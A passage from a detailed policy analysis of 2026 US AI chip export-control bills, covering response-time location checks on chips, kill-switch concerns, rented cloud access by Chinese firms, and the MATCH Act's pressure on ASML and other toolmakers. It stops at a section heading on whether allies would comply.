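Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip's owner says the chip is in a data center across the strait in Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a valid reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, even on the stricter calculation. The reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, since much of Indonesia is inside the same circle. Replies to landmarks in other cities would narrow the area, because the chip must be where all the circles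 overlap.

Indirect cable routes, router delays and the time the chip takes to compute its signature all make the chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Malaysia on a congested network. This is why the June amendment refers to mechanisms that "fail to confirm" a chip's status and allows owners a reasonable time to fix the problem before anyone has to report it.

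The precision needed also depends on how far the chip is from China. Taipei is less than 200 kilometers from the coast of Fujian province, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. In Frankfurt, a reply within 30 or 40 milliseconds would be enough. Landmarks need to be close to the chips they check, especially near China.

### What companies have built so far

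Nvidia has already built much of this. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Reuters reported at the time that the software estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia would offer it first for its Blackwell chips. In May 2025, Reuters reported that Google already tracked the location of the chips in its own data centers, citing two people with knowledge of the company's operations.

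Both systems are evidence that the technique works when the owner of the chips wants it to. An export control also has to work on owners who may not cooperate, and neither company has published a test under those conditions.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course" the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence, because he is a cosponsor and wants the bill to pass, but it is consistent with the software Nvidia announced. The association's objection is hard to reconcile with that software, which Nvidia was already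 offering.

This disagreement matters legally because all the versions with published wording limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If Commerce accepted the association's view, it could not require response-time checks in its first rule and would have to rely on inspections and attestations. Fleet Intelligence makes the association's view difficult to defend.

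Costs are less certain, and Huizenga's amendment leaves Commerce to estimate them. The check itself should be cheap. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require any physical change to the hardware for location verification. Signing a reply takes very little computation for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and landmarks are ordinary servers. Most of the expense would probably come from having people investigate chips that fail the check.

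Suppose exporters must check a million chips every day, and network faults cause one in a thousand correctly located chips to fail. That would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If the landmark tries three times and the faults are independent, the chance that a correctly located chip fails all three checks is one in a billion, so false alarms almost disappear. But faults are often not independent, since a cut cable can disconnect a whole data center for a day. The rule would need to allow for such outages without letting smugglers blame them indefinitely, and the amendment leaves that balance to Commerce.

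On-site inspections avoid false alarms of this kind but require far more staff. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also criticizes the bill for calling for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Nuclear inspectors use unannounced visits because operators who know the date can prepare. The bill's existing wording would allow Commerce to require surprise visits, but it doesn't guarantee them.

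### Back doors and off switches

Nvidia and some cybersecurity groups have objected to building controls into chips, and Chinese officials have used the idea against Nvidia's products. They often treat a location check and an off switch as the same thing. A location check provides information about where a chip is, while an off switch lets someone outside the data center stop or slow the chip. A geofence does this automatically when the chip leaves a permitted area.

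The 2025 bill gave critics some reason to link location checks to an off switch. It would have required Commerce to study methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and then to require any additional mechanisms it judged appropriate. Commerce could then have required an off switch without another vote in Congress. Huizenga's amendment drops that study and makes later mechanisms optional. It also specifies that it does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism."

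That clause offers less protection than its supporters might hope. It keeps the Act from being read as an order to require an off switch, but it does not forbid one, and another clause preserves all the powers Commerce already has under ECRA. A clause banning off switches would have been just as short. Foster has also said he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate, verified before a chip could connect. That would be close to an off switch, since a chip whose license lapsed could not operate. Foreign buyers who see the Chip Security Act as a first step can cite this plan by one of its lead sponsors.

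On July 31, 2025, before Congress had passed any chip-tracking requirement, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip. The United States had agreed two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20. The Chinese agency cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a blog post a few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually exploit any kill switch or back door built into a chip. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement that the US government promoted in the 1990s and in which researchers soon found flaws. Reber did not object to software that customers install and can remove, and Nvidia announced software of this kind four months later.

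The Chinese regulator published no technical evidence, and the timing is consistent with Khawam's explanation that Beijing wanted to protect its own chipmakers. But the fear of hidden tracking had some basis. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to be diverted. Those trackers were in the packaging and the servers, not in the chips. When Congress moved to put its chip bills into the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing's public complaint was mainly economic. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that Beijing attacked the package as a whole.

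The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects on more technical grounds, arguing that location checks would add weaknesses to the chips and put at risk the systems they run, including those of American allies. Any new program that communicates with the outside world gives attackers something else to probe, and a flaw in one that ran on every exported Nvidia chip would affect many countries at once.

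The risk depends on the design. A location check needs to receive a number, sign it and send it back, but it needs no access to the customer's data or models. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs can already produce such signatures to prove to customers that the hardware is genuine. A small program with published code would add little risk, while a large one that Nvidia could update remotely would add more, because later updates could add new functions. The Center objected to the 2025 text, which required location verification for every chip. Under the June text, a hospital or defense ministry that refuses to connect its machines to an outside server could ask for inspections instead, and Commerce would have to prioritize limiting cybersecurity risks in any later requirements.

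### Privacy and foreign buyers

Both the 2025 bill and the June amendment would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. For a Korean or Emirati company, this means a foreign government could know where its data centers are and how fast it is expanding. The response-time check adds little to what the company already tells its supplier, since it gives only a rough distance and doesn't show what the chip is computing. The record is more sensitive. Under the June text, ECRA's confidentiality rules apply to it, and Commerce must be flexible in countries whose laws restrict the export of data.

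Rehman would make the record mandatory so that governments could later use it to verify a treaty limiting AI. This would greatly change the purpose of a customs measure, and foreign governments would be more likely to resist the Act if they thought it was a step toward such a treaty.

The sponsors answer buyers by arguing that tracking could get them more chips. The 2025 bill's opening statement predicts "streamlined and larger shipments" for partners, and Commerce's reports to Congress would have to suggest where it could relax controls on chips that have the mechanisms. Countries such as Malaysia, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, might find this attractive. But the Act would make tracking compulsory and only require recommendations on relaxing controls, so a buyer would have to accept tracking first and trust BIS to loosen the rules afterward. Huizenga also says that the bill supports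 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring location verification in July 2025, so the idea has at least some sympathy in the executive branch.

Buyers who dislike the terms have few alternatives for now, because Huawei cannot meet demand for chips even in China. That could change over the life of the Act, and the June text would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year.

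### Where a location check falls short

The requirement would apply when a company exports a chip, or when an owner abroad re-exports or transfers one. It would cover chips sold before the rule took effect only if someone later moved them lawfully, so it would usually miss those that are smuggled. Millions of advanced chips are already outside the United States. Nvidia could offer its software for some of these, but the Act would not make their owners install it.

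Improvements could also take years. The June text gives Commerce two years to make its first assessment of better mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so a bill signed at the end of 2026 might not lead to a stronger requirement before the end of 2030. Rehman expects AI to advance much faster than that and wants Commerce to act well ahead of the deadlines. The Act allows this, though it is not clear that acting early would help if the first mechanisms proved unreliable.

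No location check can be fully secure against a capable government that has the chip. Each check depends on a secret key, a trustworthy landmark and sound software, and engineers regularly find faults in systems like these. The realistic aim is to make large-scale diversion more expensive and easier to detect. A smuggler would find it harder to keep thousands of chips passing repeated checks than to forge an invoice. Signed replies would also give investigators a record of when a group of chips stopped responding, which could help them find the intermediary who moved them.

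The location checks would add very little control over chips sold lawfully to China. An H200 that Tencent imports under a BIS license is supposed to be in China, and its response time can't show whether it is in Tencent's data center or a military laboratory in the same city. Inspections could show this, but BIS has had trouble carrying them out in China.

Nor can a location check detect remote access, because the chip stays where its owner says it is.

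## Remote access: renting restricted chips through the cloud

Export law covers the movement of goods, and a rented chip does not move, so a Chinese company can use a chip through the cloud that it is not allowed to import. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets BIS control exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, but a rental does not fit neatly into any of these categories. In advisory opinions starting in 2009, long before anyone trained a language model on thousands of rented chips, BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not in itself an export.

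### Renting and owning

The law treats a Chinese company differently depending on where the chips are and who owns them.

| Arrangement | Does it need a US license? | What the Remote Access Security Act would change |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips located in the United States from a US cloud company | Usually not | Commerce could require one |
| Renting chips in a third country | Since November 2026, above a set amount of computing power | Commerce could license the service itself, at any amount |
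| Owning a data center in a third country through a subsidiary | Since November 2023, for each chip the subsidiary acquires | Little |

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that, under the ownership rule, a chip for a company headquartered in China has needed a license since November 17, 2023, even if the company's data center is elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement, for the more powerful chips, into its own worldwide licensing system. When BIS shelved that system in May 2025, exporters asked whether the ownership rule still applied to those chips. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did. The same guidance let legitimate data center operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice."

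A company that rents avoids the ownership rule, because the chips belong to someone else.

### Chips in Norway, Indonesia and Malaysia

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rented chips in Norway that it had little chance of buying. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, describes a deal with the British cloud company Nscale that gave Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, access to more than 2,000 B200s. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

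The Wall Street Journal reported two similar cases in 2025. In one, INF Tech, a Shanghai company, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had installed in Jakarta. In the other, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They used the data on the drives to train a model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers, which would contain about 2,400 chips if each server held the usual eight.

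DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024, so any of these three deals could have supported a serious developer. The deals are still small compared with the largest American data centers, which hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

Payments to the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed suggest that some arrangements are far bigger. *Megaspeed's $13.3 Billion in Nvidia Deals* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that Reuters saw company records of $13.3 billion in deals with Nvidia and $3.64 billion received from Alibaba's Apex in a single month. The Apex payment is larger than the $2.4 billion in licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the whole quarter ending in October 2026. It does not show how many chips Alibaba used or what it did with them, but it suggests that Chinese companies may get more American computing power from abroad than through licensed imports.

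### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but died in the Senate. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced a bill of the same name in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act*.

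The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), consists mostly of insertions. Wherever ECRA refers to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, the bill adds remote access to the list. The new definition has four parts:

- a foreign person gains access to an item under US export jurisdiction;
- the access runs through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service;
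- the user is somewhere other than where the item is;
- the secretary of commerce determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

Commerce could then require a license for remote access, investigate violations and impose ECRA's ordinary penalties on the provider as well as the user. The definition includes merely negligent access, which would help Commerce bring civil cases against a provider that failed to check its customers. The bill leaves the standard of proof for criminal cases unchanged.

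The fourth part matters most, because until the secretary makes a determination, nothing counts as remote access under the Act and nobody needs a license. The bill sets no deadline for that determination. It only requires Commerce to keep two committees informed of regulations it expects to issue, although Representative Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said during the floor debate that the bill "demands that the administration act." Commerce must tell the committees what risk each regulation would address and how it would affect the US economy, but it does not need their approval.

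Supporters also described the bill as narrower than it is. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican and cosponsor, told the House that it defines remote access as access by persons from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text that the House passed refers to "a foreign person" and names no country. The bill also covers more than chips. Chip-design software is an item under ECRA, so Commerce could use the Act to require a license for a Chinese engineer to use it on an American server.

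The bill also doesn't say how direct the access must be. A customer who rents 1,000 GPUs clearly has access to them, but someone in Shanghai who types a question into an American chatbot also uses a distant GPU, and the definition could be read to include that. Commerce would have to decide what counts as access, which countries the control covers, how much computing power triggers it and what checks providers must make. A statute this broad can keep up with new technology, but Congress would be giving Commerce nearly all the decisions that determine whether the control works.

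### BIS acts without the statute

BIS restricted remote access before the Senate acted, through a November 2026 rule that regulates the chips rather than their rental. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers later, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs its own license, even if the chips don't move. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

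Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in combined total processing performance (TPP), at one data center or across several that operate as a unified whole. The TPP figures for Nvidia's chips show what that means:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H200s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway have a combined TPP of at least 72,000,000, six times the threshold. But a tenant just below the limit could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so 758 chips would finish that run in about five months. A company could also rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected data centers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but well for inference (running a trained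 model), because each site can run its own copy. The rule therefore restricts training more than inference.

It also exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, because BIS considers them less dangerous. ByteDance is one of the largest users of such systems. The same GPUs can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next, so a data center that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is computing.

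Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions," which could limit their supply of new chips but are not fines. BIS says it may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion, for example through import restrictions.

Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House's select committee on China, welcomed the rule. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he said it showed that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes." In its own press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely disclaim authorship of their own regulations, and the phrase suggests that the push came from outside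 Commerce.

The Act would still matter with this rule in place. The rule applies only when chips are exported, reexported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. A Chinese developer can still rent those from an American cloud company, unless the company knows that the work supports something other rules forbid, such as a weapons program. The rule also relies on a broad reading of "transfer." Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deals "contestable," and an explicit power over remote access would remove much of that doubt for the future.

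### The requirement in the defense bill

Lawler's Act (H.R. 2683) would allow the Commerce Department to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld cite McGuire as saying that the defense bill released on December 8, 2026 would oblige the department to do so. They do not list Lawler's Act among the defense bill's three main chip measures, so the requirement may be part of one of those three.

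McGuire's description gives no threshold, deadline or list of countries, and those details determine how much the provision adds. If Commerce can satisfy it with the November rule, the provision will mainly stop BIS from repealing that rule on its own. That would have some value, since BIS dropped the last worldwide chip rule by press release. If the provision requires a license for the access itself, it would also cover American data centers. In either case, Commerce could still keep the policy lenient by setting a high threshold or approving most applications.

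### Checking who the customer is

In January 2024, before it restricted anonymous cloud customers, Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses, and made sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have reported to Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could then have barred particular customers or countries.

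The proposal relied on emergency powers, not on ECRA. It was based on two executive orders, one on cyberattacks that Trump signed on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, and Biden's 2023 order on AI. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training, though the customer checks could still have relied on Trump's 2021 order.

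Even a final rule would not have covered the cases in Norway and Indonesia, because it applied only to American providers and their resellers. The November 2026 rule extends to foreign data centers and requires them to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

The hardest part of checking customers is finding out who owns them. Nscale's customer was a Singapore company called Spring, and checking that name against a list of Chinese companies would have turned up nothing. A determined buyer can add more layers of companies or have a local partner sign the contract. Supporters of customer checks can reply that the contracts are large. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, an assumed but plausible price, a customer at the threshold would pay nearly $12 million a year. A provider can afford to investigate a customer that large, and Nscale could hardly have overlooked the identity of one that supplied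 most of its revenue. The checks will work less well against a buyer that splits its business among many providers.

Much of the privacy objection also doesn't apply to contracts this large. The 2024 proposal would have made providers collect personal details about ordinary foreign customers, including people renting a single small server, while the November rule concerns companies that rent hundreds of advanced chips. The rule's recommender exemption is more intrusive, because to confirm what a customer is running, a provider may need to look at work that cloud companies normally promise not to inspect. A written statement from the customer would protect privacy better but would be easy to falsify.

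### The cost to cloud companies

Foreign cloud companies have already lost some business because of Nvidia's own restrictions. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia imposed a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the quota as a share of revenue and quotes the reaction that it "will definitely hurt business." Nscale would have missed the quota in 2025, when no more than 27 percent of its revenue came from customers other than ByteDance. A large provider could meet it and still rent tens of thousands of chips to Chinese companies, because the quota limits their share of the business, not the number of chips they can rent.

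Smaller operators in Southeast Asia also face higher compliance costs, as Wang (2026) anticipated in August in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*. Under the November rule, they must trace their customers' ownership, and most now need a license for the chips themselves.

American cloud companies worry that if Commerce used the Act to restrict rentals inside the United States, Chinese customers might move to foreign competitors. But the November rule restricts those competitors too, because it applies to data centers everywhere that use chips under US jurisdiction, whatever the owner's nationality. The remaining alternative is a cloud running on Huawei chips, which are scarce even in China. As long as demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, American providers should also be able to rent the freed capacity to other customers, though perhaps at a lower price.

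Another argument for allowing rentals is that they give Washington more control than sales do. A provider can cut off a tenant within minutes, but nobody can recall an H200 from Shenzhen. David Sacks's case for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology is therefore stronger for renting than for selling. Representative Bill Huizenga opposed rentals, telling the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." His argument fits the B200 better than the H200, because three days after he spoke, BIS's new policy opened the way for Chinese companies to buy the H200.

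## The MATCH Act: chipmaking equipment and US allies

Chinese companies would have little need to import or rent American chips if Chinese factories could make enough good ones. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, and it can grow only if those factories get the machines that make processors and memory. A few companies build the most important machines: ASML in the Netherlands; Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan; and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

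The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would stop American toolmakers from selling China machines that China cannot build itself, and would press allied governments to impose the same ban. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own export controls to that country's machines. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill on April 2, 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the Senate version, which followed on April 13. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), which lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors. On the morning of December 8, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) still described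 a delay as possible, but the defense bill released later that day included a version of the Act.

### What the machines do

A chip factory prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer. Other machines then etch material away or deposit thin new layers, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times. The printing step, called lithography, limits how small the circuits can be. In a dense pattern, the narrowest line that a single exposure can print is approximately:

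minimum line width = k × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot go below 0.25, which gives these limits for typical machines:

| Type of machine | Wavelength (nanometers) | Numerical aperture | Limit (nanometers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), dry | 193 | 0.93 | 52 |
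| DUV, immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 36 |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 10 |

Immersion machines hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows the larger aperture. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. A factory without EUV can still print finer lines than the table suggests by splitting one pattern among several immersion exposures. SMIC makes Huawei's processors this way. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so the factory makes fewer chips per machine and more of them fail. But the method works well enough that China's AI chips now depend on these older machines. The Act would mainly affect machines one generation behind EUV. Baumgartner says it would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" from China, but the Dutch government already does that.

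The bills name three other kinds of tool. One makes through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that join the stacked chips in high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Cryogenic etch equipment cuts very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures, mainly for flash memory. Cobalt deposition equipment adds thin metal films used in fine wiring.

All these machines need constant servicing, and both bills define servicing broadly enough to include remote troubleshooting, software updates, staff training and sharing "industry best practices for maintenance." Chinese factories bought many foreign tools in 2023 and 2024, when they expected tighter controls. A ban on servicing would gradually reduce what those machines can produce, which a ban on sales alone would not do.

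### Which tools and factories the original bills cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) cover a fixed list of tools, which includes all immersion DUV machines, the three other kinds of tool, and anything that already needs a license for every destination in a country of concern. Commerce and State would have to add any other tool that no country of concern makes in sufficient volume and at comparable quality.

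Under the Senate bill's version of this test, Chinese production is sufficient if it could meet 75 percent of current demand from all countries of concern. Quality is comparable if leading chipmakers elsewhere would be indifferent between the Chinese tool and the market leader's, or would prefer the Chinese one. For example, if Chinese factories want 200 etching machines of one type each year and a Chinese company can supply 120 that are as good as Lam's, it can meet only 60 percent of demand, so the tool is covered. The tool would not be covered if the company could supply 150, which is 75 percent.

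The test sensibly aims to make American companies give up sales only where Chinese customers have no good local substitute, so that the ban doesn't simply hand business to Chinese toolmakers. But both bills apply the test as of the date of enactment. Read literally, they would still cover a tool that China learned to make in 2029, and American companies couldn't sell it there even though the ban no longer caused a shortage.

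Both bills also cut off certain factories and companies from nearly all foreign equipment and parts, including older tools. The restriction covers Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and every plant that belongs to SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei or the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, even those that make simple chips for cars. It also covers Chinese toolmakers, because they use foreign components to build substitutes for foreign machines, and any company that has a joint venture, joint development agreement or similar arrangement with another covered company. Under the Senate wording, this could include a European chipmaker's plant in France if the company had a development agreement with Hua Hong.

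The countrywide ban would exempt plants in China that foreign companies already own when the Act becomes law. This would mostly protect Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which have large factories there.

### 150 days to match American controls

The Commerce and State departments would begin negotiating with allied governments as soon as the Act became law. Under the Senate text, they would have 60 days from enactment to list the covered tools and factories, 90 days to brief Congress on the talks, and 150 days to report on each ally's controls. They could extend the last deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and the defense and energy secretaries agreed.

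Months of warning would also give Chinese factories time to stock up. ASML sold 279 DUV machines worldwide in 2025, or about 115 every 150 days. The agencies would have to describe what they had done to prevent stockpiling only if they asked for the extension.

The two bills treat an ally that misses the deadline differently. Under the House bill, officials must either certify that every ally has matched the controls or list those that have not, and American controls then extend to the listed countries. The Senate bill requires a separate certification for each country. To extend controls to the Netherlands, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch could keep negotiating, say that diplomacy was not exhausted, and certify nothing. It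 would miss a legal deadline, but the bill sets no penalty for that. This matters because the White House has distanced itself from the Act. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cites a senior European official who said that the White House had described the Act to the EU as Congress's initiative.

### How American law would apply to a Dutch machine

The threat against allies depends on the foreign direct product rule and a related rule on American content. Under the content rule, BIS ordinarily controls a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts and software make up more than 25 percent of its value. The rule would not cover a €60 million lithography machine containing €3 million worth of such parts, because they make up only 5 percent of its value.

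The MATCH Act would lower the threshold to zero, so a single American part would be enough to bring a machine under US law. The House bill counts only "controlled" American content, but the Senate bill drops that word, so even an ordinary bolt could count. Both bills also cover machines made with American technology or software, and machines that contain any chip presumably designed or produced with American technology or tools. Almost every modern chip fits that description, so a machine with no American parts would still be covered if it had an electronic controller.

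BIS has already used the foreign direct product rule in this industry. Its 2020 rule on Huawei led TSMC to stop making Huawei's chips. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to chipmaking tools built abroad but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted controls of their own. The Act would stop BIS from exempting allies whose controls were weaker than the bill's. Tom's Hardware covered this change under the headline *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

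### The version in the defense bill

McGuire told Reuters that the MATCH Act in the defense bill was softened from the original. Shepardson and Freifeld paraphrase him as saying it would still stop China from buying "several critical advanced tools" that it can buy today and that rely on US technology. Neither he nor the other press accounts of December 8 and 9 identify what the negotiators removed. In the table, "unconfirmed" means those accounts do not settle the point.

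| Provision | House bill, April 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Defense bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools named | Immersion DUV and three other kinds; presumptively everything in BIS entries 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 | Immersion DUV and the same three kinds; everything in 3B993 unless it fails the test | "Several critical advanced tools" |
| Chinese companies cut off | Five chipmakers and all toolmakers | Same | Unconfirmed |
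| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Same | Unconfirmed |
| American controls if an ally refuses | Required | Required once officials certify that diplomacy failed | Ban on US technology in exports of the named tools |
| Servicing ban | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Existing foreign-owned plants in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, at least for Samsung and SK |
| Expiration | After 5 years | None | Unconfirmed |

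The Korean newspaper 부산일보 reported the exemption for Samsung and SK. McGuire's phrase "several critical advanced tools" suggests that the December bill still names tools rather than leaving the choice to Commerce, and that its list is shorter than in either April bill, probably without the broad BIS entries. The list very likely includes immersion DUV machines, because ASML and the Dutch government were still fighting the bill after its release. The bill may also still restrict servicing, since *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (Boero, 2026), written on December 9, describes both ASML's sales and its maintenance work in China as under threat.

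### The money and the objections

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), and expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. Estimates of what it could lose vary widely:

- The investment research firm Morningstar put €5 billion to €7 billion of Chinese sales at risk, but thought ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere.
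- JPMorgan expects revenue to be about 10 percent lower than projected, and earnings per share 12 percent lower. Pascoe (2026), in *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, adds the bank's worst case, in which ASML loses up to half its revenue from servicing immersion machines.
- IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a figure of up to $9 billion.

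The first two estimates are closer than they appear. If ASML could redirect just over half of €7 billion, it would lose a little over €3 billion, or about 10 percent of its 2025 sales. The $9 billion estimate looks high because it would be about a quarter of those sales, more than China's whole expected share. ASML would therefore lose sales under the Act but survive comfortably, as long as demand for its machines stays this strong.

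ASML's main public argument is about China's response, not its own losses. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the Act would speed up Chinese development of competing machines. Nieuws.nl's *ASML kritisch op Amerikaans exportverbod* (2026) reports that he hoped American politicians would see after the midterm elections that the proposal was a bad idea. David Sacks makes the same argument for selling chips, but it is weaker for machines because an imported chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can print chips for twenty years, including chips meant to replace Nvidia's. Dassen is probably right that a ban would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers, but they already have government money and orders to build such machines, and immersion lithography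 has proved very hard to copy.

American toolmakers have mixed interests in the Act. China provided roughly a third of revenue at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in their 2025 fiscal years, and the Act would cost them some of it. But they have long complained that when Washington bars them from a sale, Dutch and Japanese competitors make it instead. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill is meant in part to fix this uneven playing field, and Senator Pete Ricketts' office promises to level it in the title of *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). The worst outcome for these companies would be an Act that tightened American controls immediately but let allied controls lag, which the Senate bill's certification would permit.

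The Dutch government objects mainly to the method. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government called the Act's reach unacceptable between partners, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) cites sovereignty as well as the economic risk. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given existing agreements, and his trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on December 9 to lobby against it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should settle export controls by discussion. The Senate bill's preamble likewise calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path to alignment."

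Japan has about as much to lose. 葉 lists Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon as facing the same pressure as ASML, but quotes no Japanese official. Since July 2023, Japan has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking tools under rules that do not name China. Refusing all exports to a list of Chinese companies would be a much more open break with Beijing.

Responding to the package of chip bills in July 2026, Liu Chang, the spokesman for China's embassy in Washington, said that Beijing rejected "inserting negative content about China" into American legislation, Chow reports. He called on Washington to stop "politicising" and "weaponising" trade and to respect free-trade rules. He threatened no specific retaliation, but China has recently retaliated against the Dutch. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, China blocked exports from the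 company's Chinese plants, and European carmakers soon worried about running out of parts. The Dutch government would have to expect something similar if it matched American controls.

### Would allies comply or remove American parts?

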